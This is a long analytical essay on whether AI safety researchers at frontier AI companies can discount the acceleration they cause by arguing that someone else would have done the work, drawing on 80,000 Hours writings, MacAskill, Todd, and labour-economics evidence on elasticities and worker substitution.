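# The replaceability argument for discounting how much safety researchers at AI companies speed up AI

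## What the replaceability argument says

According to the replaceability argument, a person considering a job that does both good and harm may discount most of the harm, because whoever took the job instead would have done the same harm. The philosopher William MacAskill used the argument in 2014 to defend well-paid but morally controversial careers for people who donate much of their pay. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, it comes up when people decide whether to work for the companies whose technology worries them.

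A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, might offer a job on its safety team to a researcher who has worked on AI safety at a university for some years. She would have better models to study and far more computing power than she has now. Her project would be to make the company's next model follow instructions more reliably. If she succeeds, the model will less often do things that nobody asked for, but it will also sell better, and the company will have more money to train its successor. She thinks that very powerful AI could end in catastrophe and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. She has to decide how much the help she would give the company should count against taking the job.

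### Capabilities work, safety work and acceleration

Safety work is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Capabilities work is work that makes AI systems more capable, whether or not that was its aim, so one project can easily be both.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, say safety research has a capabilities externality when work meant to improve some measure of safety also makes the model more capable in general. Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by being more honest about what it knows or by knowing more, which also makes it more capable. A much-debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they rate highly. The careers charity 80,000 Hours notes in *Should you work at a frontier AI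 company?* (2023) that RLHF made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who advises engineers against joining any frontier developer in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), also includes tests for dangerous abilities, since a developer can use the same tests as targets for its next product.

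Labeling work as safety research does little to show how much it advances capabilities. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), people tend to treat whatever safety teams publish as safety research, even when the same work would count as an ordinary capabilities paper if it had a different framing and different authors. Still, plenty of safety work does little to advance capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring the effects of research on both safety and capabilities, and they show that researchers can improve anomaly detection (a model's ability to flag inputs unlike its training data) without much gain in general accuracy. The researcher's project on following instructions mixes safety and capabilities gains much more.

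Acceleration is how much sooner a given level of AI capability arrives because of an action. One of the eleven anonymous experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* distinguishes work that removes a technical bottleneck, such as by making training more efficient, from work that speeds up AI by encouraging others to invest. Most of the acceleration caused by a safety researcher at an AI company would come through investment.

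People worried about AI risk object to acceleration mainly because it leaves less time to prepare. Another expert gives a numerical example. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as able as people in all areas) to experiment on, and 10 years with it, and suppose the world has only five years between the first AGI and disaster. Those five years are enough to solve half the problem. The other half needs ten years of work beforehand, and every year of acceleration takes one of those years away. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that take over AI research, points out that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI progress. Safety research may also be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure.

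The economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), quantifies the harm of speeding up AI. Gan models the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and defines the "value of a month" as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard of that period. In the main scenario, three competing developers get through the period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the value of a month is 8.3 per cent. In terms of probability, a month's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to a little under 73. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario and does not offer them as estimates, so the calculation illustrates how speeding up AI adds risk but does not indicate how large the danger is.

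Delay does not always help, even in this model. It helps because safety researchers learn something every month that makes each later AI model less dangerous. But it also means the world lives with each AI model for longer. If the danger came only from having such models in use, and were the same at every level of capability, slowing down would add risk. 80,000 Hours raises other doubts about slowing down. Computing power may keep growing whatever researchers do, so slowing down now could lead to a faster and more dangerous burst of progress later. An unusually careful company that moves quickly might also leave less room for careless ones. Anyone fully persuaded by these points doesn't need the replaceability argument, because they see no harm to discount. The argument is for people who think acceleration is bad and want to know how much of it they are responsible for.

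### The four premises

In the researcher's own voice, the argument runs as follows.

- P1: If I stay away, someone else does the capabilities work.
- P2: They do about as much of it, about as soon.
- P3: Nobody would replace the good I would do inside to the same degree.
- P4: Only the difference I make counts.
- Conclusion: When I value the job, I may set the acceleration near zero.

Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she acts and what would happen if she didn't. The replaced share, r, is the fraction of her contribution that others would have made without her. It runs from 0, where others would have made none of it, to 1, where they would have made all of it. Suppose her work, taken by itself, brings some capability forward by ten days. If r is 0.9, she has accelerated AI by one day, and if r is 0.5, by five. P1 and P2 together amount to the claim that r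 is close to 1 for the capabilities side of her work, and under P4 she need count only the share that others would not have contributed.

P2 is much more demanding than P1, because a company can fill the post and still get less done. 80,000 Hours points out that hiring selects for performance, if imperfectly, so an offer is some evidence that she would do the work better than the runner-up, and therefore do more harm if the work is harmful. Delay also matters. If the company needs another four months to find the runner-up, some of the work comes four months late.

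Without P3, the argument would discount the good she does along with the harm. If someone else would have done her safety work equally well, it would make no difference whether she took the job. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025), written shortly before he joined a frontier developer's safety team, Bilal Chughtai observes that far more people want to work on such teams than the teams can hire, and that it is unclear how much worse the next candidate would be. This gives P1 some support, but these applicants want to do safety work, so it is at least as much of a problem for P3.

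Her case has a further difficulty because the same result does both the good and the harm. Whether r is high or low for both effects depends on whether somebody else would soon have made the model follow instructions just as well. For P3 to hold, the good has to come from something separate from the capabilities gain, perhaps her choice of problems or a warning that she would give and the runner-up would not.

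P4 is an ethical claim, and facts about hiring have no bearing on it. 80,000 Hours, which considers the replaceability argument fairly weak anyway, adds that there is a strong common-sense case against doing work one believes is harmful overall, even if someone else would otherwise do it. Someone who applies this to the capabilities side of a mixed job can fully accept P1, P2 and P3 and still decline the job.

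Rogero finds three assumptions in what he calls "Better me than the alternative": that the newcomer is no better at building AI than another engineer, that the newcomer does improve safety, and that no work outside the company would do more good. He accepts that the first, which is close to P2, may well be true, though he would not want humanity's future to depend on his being mediocre at his job. The third is not part of the replaceability argument, which concerns only how much harm to attribute to a researcher for speeding up AI. A researcher could correctly count that harm as zero and still do more good in a government institute.

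### A worker, a discovery, a company

The claim that "someone else would have done it" can be about a worker in a job, a discovery, or a whole company, and each version needs different evidence.

A worker is replaceable if, without them, the employer would have hired someone about as good. Whether this is true depends on how many able people apply and what they would be doing otherwise.

A discovery is replaceable if other people would have made it at about the same time, which hardly depends on who holds the researcher's post. A company might leave the post empty for a year and see a rival publish her result within a month, or fill the post in a week with someone who never has her idea. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted notes that some capabilities work makes less difference because it closely resembles what others are doing anyway. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defends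 that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) partly by arguing that others would have done it.

A company is replaceable if the rest of the industry would reach the same capabilities at nearly the same time without it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains his decision to leave a grantmaker for Anthropic, a leading AI developer. He imagines the field with and without Anthropic and feels worse about the version without it, but adds that a fair comparison must also consider what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. The only viable justification he sees for any company trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is that someone else may build it anyway.

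These claims are easy to confuse. Having many applicants for every post is evidence that workers are replaceable, but it is little evidence that companies are, since the applicants could not do this work if nobody were building frontier models. Similarly, a close race between companies does not show that anyone else was about to think of one team's best idea.

### Replaced, small and unpredictable effects

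People often mix the replaceability argument with two others that lead to much the same place.

The claim that a single person is a very small part of the field is different from the claim that she is replaceable. An expert in the 80,000 Hours collection estimates that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person is an increase of one part in 6,000. That newcomer makes the field grow from 6,000 people to 6,001. If she is fully replaceable, the field stays at 6,000, because she takes a place that someone else would have filled. The head of research at a large company may be replaceable without being a small part of the field, and an obscure specialist may be a small part that nobody could replace. Christiano makes both claims about RLHF within a few lines, but a reader could accept either one and reject the other.

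A small effect still counts. If progress were proportional to headcount, one part in 6,000 of a year's progress would be about an hour and a half. In Gan's scenario, bringing everything forward by that much raises the chance of catastrophe by roughly four in 100,000. That risk may be worth taking, and the expert with the NeurIPS figure thinks the safety benefits of having such a person inside are likely to be much larger. But weighing the risk against the benefits still means counting the risk. Another expert in the collection would reject the assumption that everyone contributes equally, on the grounds that a few top researchers and engineers account for a large part of total progress.

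The other argument is that nobody can tell what the acceleration would lead to, so it should not affect the decision. This argument has some merit. One expert lists effects of faster progress that pull in opposite directions: less time for work on safety and governance, but also fewer groups building AGI at the critical moment, and less time for geopolitics to change, for better or worse. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, argues that although most consequences of any action are unpredictable when we decide, this is not a problem in simple cases, because we can reasonably treat the unknown effects with indifference. For harder cases, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop a rule that people should decide by the effects they are not clueless about and set the others aside.

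Someone who reasons this way admits ignorance, whereas someone who argues from replaceability claims to know that a runner-up exists, roughly how good that person is, and how soon they could start. Not knowing these things doesn't support the argument. 80,000 Hours draws the opposite conclusion, advising people to assume that more talent means more work done because replaceability is usually too hard to model. A less drastic response is to take an average. If the researcher thinks r is as likely to be 0.2 as 0.8, she should count half of the acceleration.

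Kollin and colleagues conclude that their rule, which sets aside unpredictable effects, favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future. If a researcher does safety work mainly for the sake of humanity's long-run survival, a rule that excludes the acceleration she causes could also exclude much of the benefit of her work.

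## Counterfactual impact and the chain of replacements

P1 and P2 compare the researcher with whoever would have the job if she did not. People first made this comparison about jobs that do good, and later used it to excuse jobs that do harm.

80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference*, which was online by March 2012, opens with someone at a car crash who pushes the paramedics aside to give first aid to their own injured mother. She survives with permanent spinal damage, but the paramedics would have brought her through unharmed. Although the rescuer saved her life, the only difference they made was the spinal injury. The post applies this reasoning to careers. Jobs with a reputation for doing good attract many strong applicants, so if one person turns a job down, someone nearly as good will take it. Unless a person has special talents, the difference they make by taking such a job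 is "almost zero".

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013, in print 2014) contains the best-known example. Sophie, a recent graduate, can work as a doctor in the developing world for $50,000 a year, or take a career that pays $150,000 and give two-thirds of it away. Suppose that as a doctor she would save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, someone slightly less good would do it and save perhaps nine, so by taking it she saves only one additional life a week. Her donations are much harder to replace, because whoever took the lucrative job instead would probably give away very little.

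In this example Sophie's replaced share, r, is 0.9. MacAskill uses 0.5 when he estimates how much more good a typical graduate could do by donating than by working for a charity, which means that half the good of the charity job would have happened anyway. He also assumes that the graduate's donations pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the graduate's own would be. Donating then makes 40 times the difference. With r at 0.9 it would make 200 times the difference, so the result depends heavily on r, which nobody had measured.

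80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* (March 2012) applies the same subtraction to harm when it defends going into investment banking in order to donate. In MacAskill's example, if Sophie refuses a job at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it, and there is no reason to think she would cause more carbon dioxide emissions than that engineer. A safety researcher reasons the same way when she discounts how much she speeds up AI. MacAskill also answers objections about harm and integrity, which bear on P4.

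### What happens to the runner-up

The subtraction leaves out what the people Sophie displaces do next. If she takes the charity job, the doctor who would have saved nine lives a week in it will probably find work at another charity and save lives there, perhaps in a post that a third doctor would otherwise have had. Likewise, if she takes the petrochemical job, the engineer who loses it to her may go to another oil company.

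In the master's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012), the founder of 80,000 Hours, calls comparing a person only with their hypothetical replacement the "Simple Analysis". This comparison fails because someone else would have taken the replacement's previous place, and so on down a chain, which Todd calls the "Iteration Effect". The "Sophisticated Analysis" adds up what changes at every step. Todd still thought that consequences counted this way usually settle which career is ethically better.

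MacAskill also concedes, in a footnote to Sophie's case, that replacement can be "considerably more complex", and he sets the matter aside because it does not affect the basic philosophical point. That is reasonable if the point is only that doing good differs from making a difference. But someone who wants to know how much harm to discount can't ignore the complications, because the size of the discount depends on them.

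According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), MacAskill distinguished a "simple view", "simplistic replaceability" and "correct replaceability". The simple view fits someone who takes credit for everything done in the job, while simplistic replaceability fits someone who subtracts what the runner-up would have done. Correct replaceability also counts all the other jobs affected by the decision to take the job.

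A chain with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Only posts at AI companies count as AI posts here, since the question is about acceleration. A frontier developer has a post that somebody is certain to fill. The researcher takes it, so the runner-up has to look elsewhere, and one of three things happens:

- With probability 0.3, the runner-up takes an AI post that would otherwise have stayed empty. The AI companies have one more researcher than they would have had.
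- With probability 0.5, the runner-up takes an AI post that the next person would otherwise have had. That person now has to look elsewhere and faces the same three possibilities.
- With probability 0.2, the runner-up leaves AI, and the total is the same as it would have been without her.

Let E be the expected number of researchers added. Then

E = 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × E + 0.2 × 0,

which gives E = 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The same answer comes from following the chain. The first displaced candidate adds 0.3 of a researcher on average, the second adds 0.15, the third 0.075, and the series sums to 0.6. The Simple Analysis would have put the number at zero, because somebody was certain to fill the first post.

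The probability of 0.5 determines how long the chain tends to be. With that probability fixed, E depends on how the chain ends, since its value of 0.6 also equals 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), the share of chains that end in an empty post. If the runner-up had a 0.05 chance of finding an empty post and a 0.45 chance of leaving AI, E would fall to 0.1. If those two chances were swapped, E would be 0.9. Competition for the first post could be equally strong in all three cases.

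80,000 Hours had noticed the chain in its March 2012 post on banking but judged its effects small because banking is so competitive. A queue for nearly every job in the industry would justify that conclusion, because most chains would then end with someone leaving the industry, but a queue for only the best jobs would not. How often chains in AI end this way depends on the supply of researchers and the demand for them.

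The researcher's move also opens a post at her university, which starts a second chain. Suppose that one time in ten, the university fills that post with someone from an AI company whom the company never replaces. On average, that removes 0.1 of a researcher from the companies, so the net addition falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

### Four ways of counting

A headcount leaves out differences in how good people are. Suppose again that the researcher's work, taken by itself, would bring some capability forward by ten days, and the runner-up's by nine. She takes the post, and the runner-up goes to a second company and displaces someone worth eight days. That person goes to a third company and displaces someone worth seven, who leaves AI. Each of the three companies now has someone one day better than it would have had, so the total acceleration is three days. This equals her ten days minus the seven of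 the person who left, because the contributions of the people between them cancel out.

Baseball statisticians make a similar comparison when they calculate a player's "wins above replacement". They compare the player with a substitute the team could easily call up, who is usually much worse than the next-best player. For a career, the equivalent is someone barely good enough to get into the field.

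If the chain ends in an empty post, though, nobody leaves, and all ten of her days are extra. With the earlier probabilities, that happens 60 per cent of the time. If the person who leaves in the other cases would always have sped up AI by seven days, she adds only three, and the expected acceleration is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3, or 7.2 days.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Acceleration |
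|---|---|---|
| Everything she does in the job | 10 | 10 days |
| The difference from the runner-up | 10 − 9 | 1 day |
| The difference from someone who only just gets into the field | 10 − 7 | 3 days |
| The difference to all the companies together | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 | 7.2 days |

The last row gives the relevant value of r, 0.28, whereas the comparison with the runner-up gives 0.9. With these numbers, ignoring replaceability altogether, which means setting r to 0, is more accurate than using the runner-up comparison.

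Nobody can observe the world without her, so the accuracy of the last row depends on guesses. The third row is easier to estimate, because most people in a field have met colleagues who barely got in, but the estimate depends on how the field is defined. The weakest researcher at a frontier developer is very different from the weakest programmer in the software industry. The baseball comparison also assumes that someone always fills the position immediately, as happens on a team but often not at a company.

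Comparing oneself with the runner-up is especially misleading when choosing between fields of different sizes. If ten people span the same range of ability as a thousand, the average gap between one person and the next is about a hundred times as large. Someone in the smaller field therefore seems much harder to replace, even if the gaps cancel out further down the chain.

The 7.2 days could still be too high, because the calculation assumes that people get as much done wherever they work. A researcher at a frontier developer relies on computing power and colleagues that a weaker company may not have. If displaced candidates achieved nothing elsewhere, the estimate would go back to one day. So the discount is easier to defend for an offer from a company far ahead of its rivals than for an offer from one of several similar companies.

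The other reason is diminishing returns, which Benjamin Todd illustrates with medicine in the podcast interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Britain's roughly 100,000 doctors already treat the patients in most need, so one more doctor does much less good than the average doctor. Similarly, an AI post that would otherwise have stayed empty may be one the company could easily do without.

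### How close the runner-up is

So far we have assumed that the runner-up is nine-tenths as good as the researcher. In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Robert Wiblin tested that sort of assumption by simulating random pools of applicants in a spreadsheet. If ability at a job follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as the pool grows and settles at around 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the best applicant is a modest setback.

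Wiblin also tried a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, as with incomes or academic citations. With this distribution, the gap grew as more people applied. A bigger pool contains more people who might come close to the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, and this second effect was stronger. With a less extreme distribution, the two effects balanced and the gap stayed the same. Having more applicants can therefore make the person who gets the job harder to replace.

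Wiblin was unsure which distribution real jobs follow. Some evidence suggested a normal distribution even for complex work such as medicine, but he suspected that research has a long upper tail. Employers also misjudge people, and when he added these errors to the model, the gaps shrank.

Being one of many hires makes a researcher more replaceable only if she was near the bottom of the company's list. He found that in the log-normal model, the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the difference between the first and second. A company that hires ten people at once would therefore lose little if it got the eleventh instead of the tenth. But if its first choice turns it down, the company still ends up with the eleventh, and it loses more than it would in a search for one person, where the second applicant would replace the first.

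### The 2015 retraction

People in effective altruism, the movement around MacAskill and 80,000 Hours, were soon using replaceability as a general excuse for working in harmful industries. The programmer Ben Kuhn objected in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, partly because outsiders know too little about how companies hire to tell, except in rare cases, what would have happened otherwise. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that this uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that one more applicant means one more worker. He thought people who don't know should default to the ordinary economic estimate, that an extra applicant adds somewhere between zero and one worker.

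Todd also commented. He agreed that people misused the idea but said that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that a person's net direct impact in a harmful career is zero. The banking post supports him, since it says that some harm remains. The "almost zero" in the car-crash post was about careers that do good.

In July 2015 Todd conceded more, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He wrote that the charity had at times presented a misleadingly simple view, in which people could just compare themselves with whoever would otherwise have taken the job, and their direct impact was typically near zero. He added that it had also used this view to partly defend potentially harmful jobs.

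He named two misuses. Some people considering a harmful job, perhaps in finance, concluded that the harm did not matter because someone else would do it anyway. Others considering a job at a very effective charity concluded that they would achieve little there, for the same reason. A safety researcher who treats her acceleration of AI as near zero is making the first argument, and she needs P3 to avoid the second.

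Todd still accepted the basic idea that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would have done some of them. But this shows only that true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. A large harm would still be large if the true figure were half the apparent one.

He gave three reasons why the true figure might be a large part of the apparent one. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and then the person is not replaceable at all. The person who gets the offer is the top candidate and may be much better than the next. And the candidate who misses out can work elsewhere, which starts the chain of effects he had described in his thesis. He added that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation or encourage others to do such work.

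These reasons show that nobody should assume r is close to 1, but not that r is usually low. The second reason relies partly on what employers said. They often told 80,000 Hours that good people were hard to find, but Wiblin later acknowledged that employers may overrate their first choice.

Todd apologised on behalf of 80,000 Hours for the simple version and for being slow to correct it. He explained that he had wanted to publish a fuller analysis first and never found the time. He feared that the simple version had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own. He did not mention anyone who might have taken a harmful job because of it.

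In the 2020 interview, he sketched part of that analysis. He divided a person's true impact by their apparent impact and called the result the replaceability factor, which equals 1 − r. He guessed that this factor averages about 0.5 when only the effect of supply and demand is considered. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, called that number "suspiciously convenient".

He also argued that the extremes balance out. If nobody else could do the job, the person who takes it makes the whole difference. If somebody equally good could do it, taking the job frees the other candidate to do something else useful. If it didn't, he pointed out, extra talented people could never add anything to a field. Koehler objected that this fails when there are no other good openings. If the world had only a hundred posts worth having, whoever took the hundredth would leave the next person with nothing comparable to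 do.

A lack of other openings at AI companies would strengthen the researcher's case for discounting acceleration, because the runner-up would be less likely to speed up AI elsewhere. The runner-up's goals also matter, and Todd thinks the freed person counts for most when they care about the same problem. A runner-up who cares about AI safety might go to a university or government institute, where they could do useful safety work and add little to the companies' progress, but one who mainly wants to build powerful models would probably join a rival.

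In 2015, Todd suggested that job candidates ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. The answer would help the researcher estimate the first link of the chain. To estimate the rest, she would also need to know where the company's rejected finalists usually end up.

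## Whether one more applicant means one more researcher

Because nobody can follow displaced candidates from job to job through a whole industry, economists look at pay instead. When one more person is willing to do a kind of work, pay for it falls very slightly, employers hire slightly more people, and some workers leave for something else. The workforce grows by one person minus those who leave. P1 implies that this growth is about zero for AI research, because someone else would do the work if the researcher stayed away.

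### Supply, demand and one more worker

The elasticity of labour demand, ε_d, is the percentage by which the number of workers employers want rises when pay falls by one per cent. The elasticity of labour supply, ε_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work falls after the same pay cut.

Suppose that N equally good people work in a market, and that everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one. A newcomer is willing to work for the same pay. Pay falls by x per cent to make room for her, with two effects:

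- Employers create ε_d × x × N/100 jobs.
- ε_s × x × N/100 of the other workers leave.

Together these must open exactly one place, so

(ε_d + ε_s) × x × N/100 = 1.

It follows that x × N/100 = 1/(ε_d + ε_s), and therefore

jobs created = ε_d/(ε_d + ε_s).

The remaining ε_s/(ε_d + ε_s) of her place comes from people who leave. If everyone's work is equally valuable, this fraction is the replaced share, r. The size of the market doesn't affect this fraction, because in a larger market pay falls by less but more people respond to the fall.

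This is a standard result. *Shifts in demand and supply*, from CORE Econ's free economics textbook, derives it for straight-line supply and demand curves and notes that the increase is always more than zero and less than one. *Supply and Demand Changes* gives the version with elasticities, which holds for any smooth curves if the change is small, and adding one person is a very small change.

In a market of 1,000 people where ε_d is 1 and ε_s is 3, one more applicant lowers pay by 0.025 per cent. On average, employers create 0.25 of a job and 0.75 of a person leaves, so r is 0.75. If the researcher's work would by itself bring some capability forward by ten days, her net effect is to bring it forward by two and a half days. If ε_d is 2 and ε_s is 0.5, pay falls by 0.04 per cent, employers create 0.8 of a job, r is 0.2, and her net effect is eight days.

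For r to reach 0.9, supply has to be nine times as elastic as demand. That requires either that people readily leave AI research when pay falls a little, or that employers hire few additional researchers when pay falls. Both are possible, but a company having had other good applicants doesn't establish either one.

### A change too small to notice

Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, the economist who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2014 analysis at the request of MacAskill and Todd, accepted that no company cuts salaries by 0.025 per cent because one more person applied. Adjusting to such a small change costs a firm more than it gains. But firms would react to a thousand new workers, and a firm that has ignored many small changes will eventually find it worth revising its plans. Any one additional applicant could lead the firm to make that revision.

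Suppose that firms create 250 jobs each time another thousand people become available. Nearly all newcomers then have no effect on the number of jobs, but each has a one in a thousand chance of triggering 250 new ones. On average, each newcomer adds a quarter of a job, as in the first case above.

The average is the right number only for a researcher who doesn't know where she comes in the sequence. If she knows that a company fixed its headcount last month and won't reconsider it until next year, she is unlikely to change it soon, although she may still influence the next review.

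### Caps, transferable skills and devoted workers

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought that the number of workers one more applicant adds would vary by industry. Where places are capped, as they are for trainee barristers and doctors in Britain, one more applicant adds almost no one. The same is true where pay is above the level at which supply would match demand. This can happen because of a binding minimum wage, as in his example of the Asian garment industry, or because employers choose to pay more in the expectation of better work. AI researchers need no licence, but a company that pays very well and fills a fixed number of posts would have much the same effect.

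Without a cap, the answer depends on how easily people can find work elsewhere. Bankers and consultants have skills that many industries want, so they leave readily when pay falls, and a newcomer adds less than half a job. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan credits Christiano with the point that this is usual in narrowly defined industries. People who work for charities often care a lot about doing so and stay when pay falls, so a newcomer there probably adds between half a job and one. AI research resembles both. A good machine learning engineer can find well-paid work elsewhere in the software industry, but many people in the field, especially safety researchers, have strong reasons of their own for being there.

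On the demand side, he suspected that employers in knowledge-based industries change their hiring little when pay changes, because they cannot easily replace people with anything else. AI systems that do research weaken this reason. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can. But its model treats the tasks as complements, meaning that more of one kind cannot easily make up for a lack of another, so people would remain hard to replace for tasks AI could not yet do.

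A company that employs much of a profession may have to raise pay for its existing staff to attract one more person, so a new hire costs it more than one salary. How this affects the number of jobs added by one more applicant depends on the shape of the supply curve. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected the number to be slightly larger, but if supply and demand are straight lines of equal steepness, one more applicant adds only a third of a job where there is a single employer, compared with half a job in a competitive market.

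Measured elasticities do little to narrow the range. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites one study that estimated the elasticity of nurses' supply to an individual hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and another that estimated it at 0.1. If the demand elasticity ε_d is 1, those estimates imply that one more applicant adds between 0.21 and 0.91 of a job.

Todd estimated this for British doctors in a part he wrote of Lewis's *How many lives does a doctor save?* (2015). He set ε_d at 0.5 and ε_s at 0.75, an average for all jobs, and reported that each extra person willing to be a doctor adds 0.6 of a doctor. This seems to be a slip, since the formula gives 0.4 with those numbers, and 0.6 is the share displaced. However, he describes a health service with a limited budget that hires more doctors when each one costs less, which fits a higher ε_d. An employer that always spends the same total on pay has an ε_d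 of 1, which gives 0.57 of a doctor.

### Firms that hire everyone above a bar

Kuhn's main objection in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* was that some firms have no fixed number of posts to fill. He described the trading firm Jane Street as hiring every qualified person it could find, so that a new recruit took nobody's place, and called this threshold hiring. Under threshold hiring, ε_d is infinite, so each qualified applicant adds one whole job and r is zero. Kuhn granted that such a firm should perhaps spend more on recruitment, but he thought people should base their decisions on what firms actually do. He suspected threshold hiring was common in software and finance, but called his evidence "highly anecdotal".

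O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepted the point for Jane Street and for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had trouble finding suitable staff. He expected it to apply to highly specialised jobs but rarely to junior ones.

In the comments on Kuhn's post, Christiano asked how a firm like Jane Street had arrived at its hiring bar. Such a firm wants anyone who will make it money, and how much a trader makes depends on how many others are chasing the same opportunities. The bar therefore rises slowly as people enter finance and falls as they leave, though it looks fixed to the people doing the hiring. If a thousand newcomers eventually raise the bar enough to exclude 600 others, each newcomer has added 0.4 of a worker on average, and the people excluded may have applied to other firms. For this reason, Christiano was wary of treating any elasticity as infinite.

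Kuhn and Christiano could both be right, because Kuhn describes what happens when someone is hired and Christiano describes what happens after the hiring bar has moved. If the bar takes two years to adjust, the developers have a whole extra researcher for those two years. Christiano's mechanism also depends on researchers competing for the same opportunities, as traders compete for the same profits. But one researcher's result can give others more to work on, and then there is less reason for the bar to rise.

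A long list of rejected applicants doesn't show whether one more would add a researcher, because that depends on why the company rejected them. If most were good enough and the company ran out of posts, another applicant adds nobody, but if none was good enough, an applicant who met the bar would add one researcher. The researcher could ask the company whether it would have hired both her and the runner-up. A yes would suggest that it hires everyone above a bar, and a no would suggest that she is taking someone else's place.

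Todd commented on the same post that in a standard job market one more person adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. The figure is 0.2 if supply is four times as elastic as demand, and 0.8 if demand is four times as elastic as supply. He gave no data for the range, so it is best read as a judgement about which elasticities are plausible. It puts r in the same range, and Todd concluded that the reduction was too small for people to treat their direct contribution as negligible. Someone who relies on P1 needs a reason to think that AI research falls outside this range.

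### Where the market ends

The number of researchers that one more applicant adds depends on how broadly the market is defined. A single company with many similar competitors can hire as many people as it wants at the going rate, so the supply of workers to it is extremely elastic. If the researcher turns it down, it hires someone else and its headcount stays the same. Supply is less elastic for all frontier developers together, because someone who misses out at one can join another without leaving the market. It is less elastic still for the whole software industry, because few programmers leave the industry over a small change in pay. One more applicant might therefore add nobody to the company, half a person to the frontier developers and nearly a whole person to the software industry.

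For acceleration, the relevant labour market is everyone whose work advances frontier AI. Defining the market as a single company makes r look too high, because it ignores what displaced candidates do for the company's rivals. Defining it as all of software is too broad, because that includes people who build payroll systems. The market has no sharp boundary, since people move easily between some occupations and rarely between others. *The impact of labour demand shocks when occupational labour supplies are heterogeneous* (2025) uses German records of job moves to estimate separate elasticities for different pairs of occupations.

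Most of the good evidence is about single firms. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at German firms with three to 30 full-time employees, and compared each firm with a similar one without a death. At the first yearly count after a death, firms had on average 0.34 fewer workers than they would otherwise have had. A year later the gap was 0.12, and after that it was undetectable. So these firms replaced people, but over a year or two, and the estimated cost of replacing someone was higher where few local workers had the right skills. The study does not show whether the new workers' previous employers replaced them.

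Lotteries for the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers, provide more direct evidence of what happens when a firm can hire one more person. Two studies compared firms that won with firms that lost. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2021), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, found that one more visa crowded out about 1.5 other workers, though their other methods gave figures from 0.7 to 1.5. Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, found that one more win raised a firm's employment by 0.83 workers.

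The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) lists reasons why the two studies might disagree. Doran and colleagues studied about 2,750 employers, which were larger than those typical of the programme, and assumed that every visa won in the lottery meant one more H-1B worker. Mahajan and colleagues studied about 20,000 employers but had to infer which ones had lost the lottery, because the government had not kept the records.

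Even the higher figure only weakly supports the idea that one more applicant means nearly one more researcher. Most of the 0.83 were workers without degrees, whom firms took on as they grew. The number of graduates rose by only about 0.4. Firms with fewer than ten employees grew by a full worker for each win, but large firms, which are more like frontier developers, grew much less. Mahajan and colleagues also say their results cannot show what happens across the whole market.

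Some evidence on whole labor markets comes from other kinds of work. Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler (2017), in *Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment*, found that employment among local Germans fell sharply when Germany let Czech workers commute to jobs near the border. Almost all of the fall came from employers hiring fewer locals, and very little from locals losing jobs. This displacement is easy to miss because nobody can point to a person who was pushed out.

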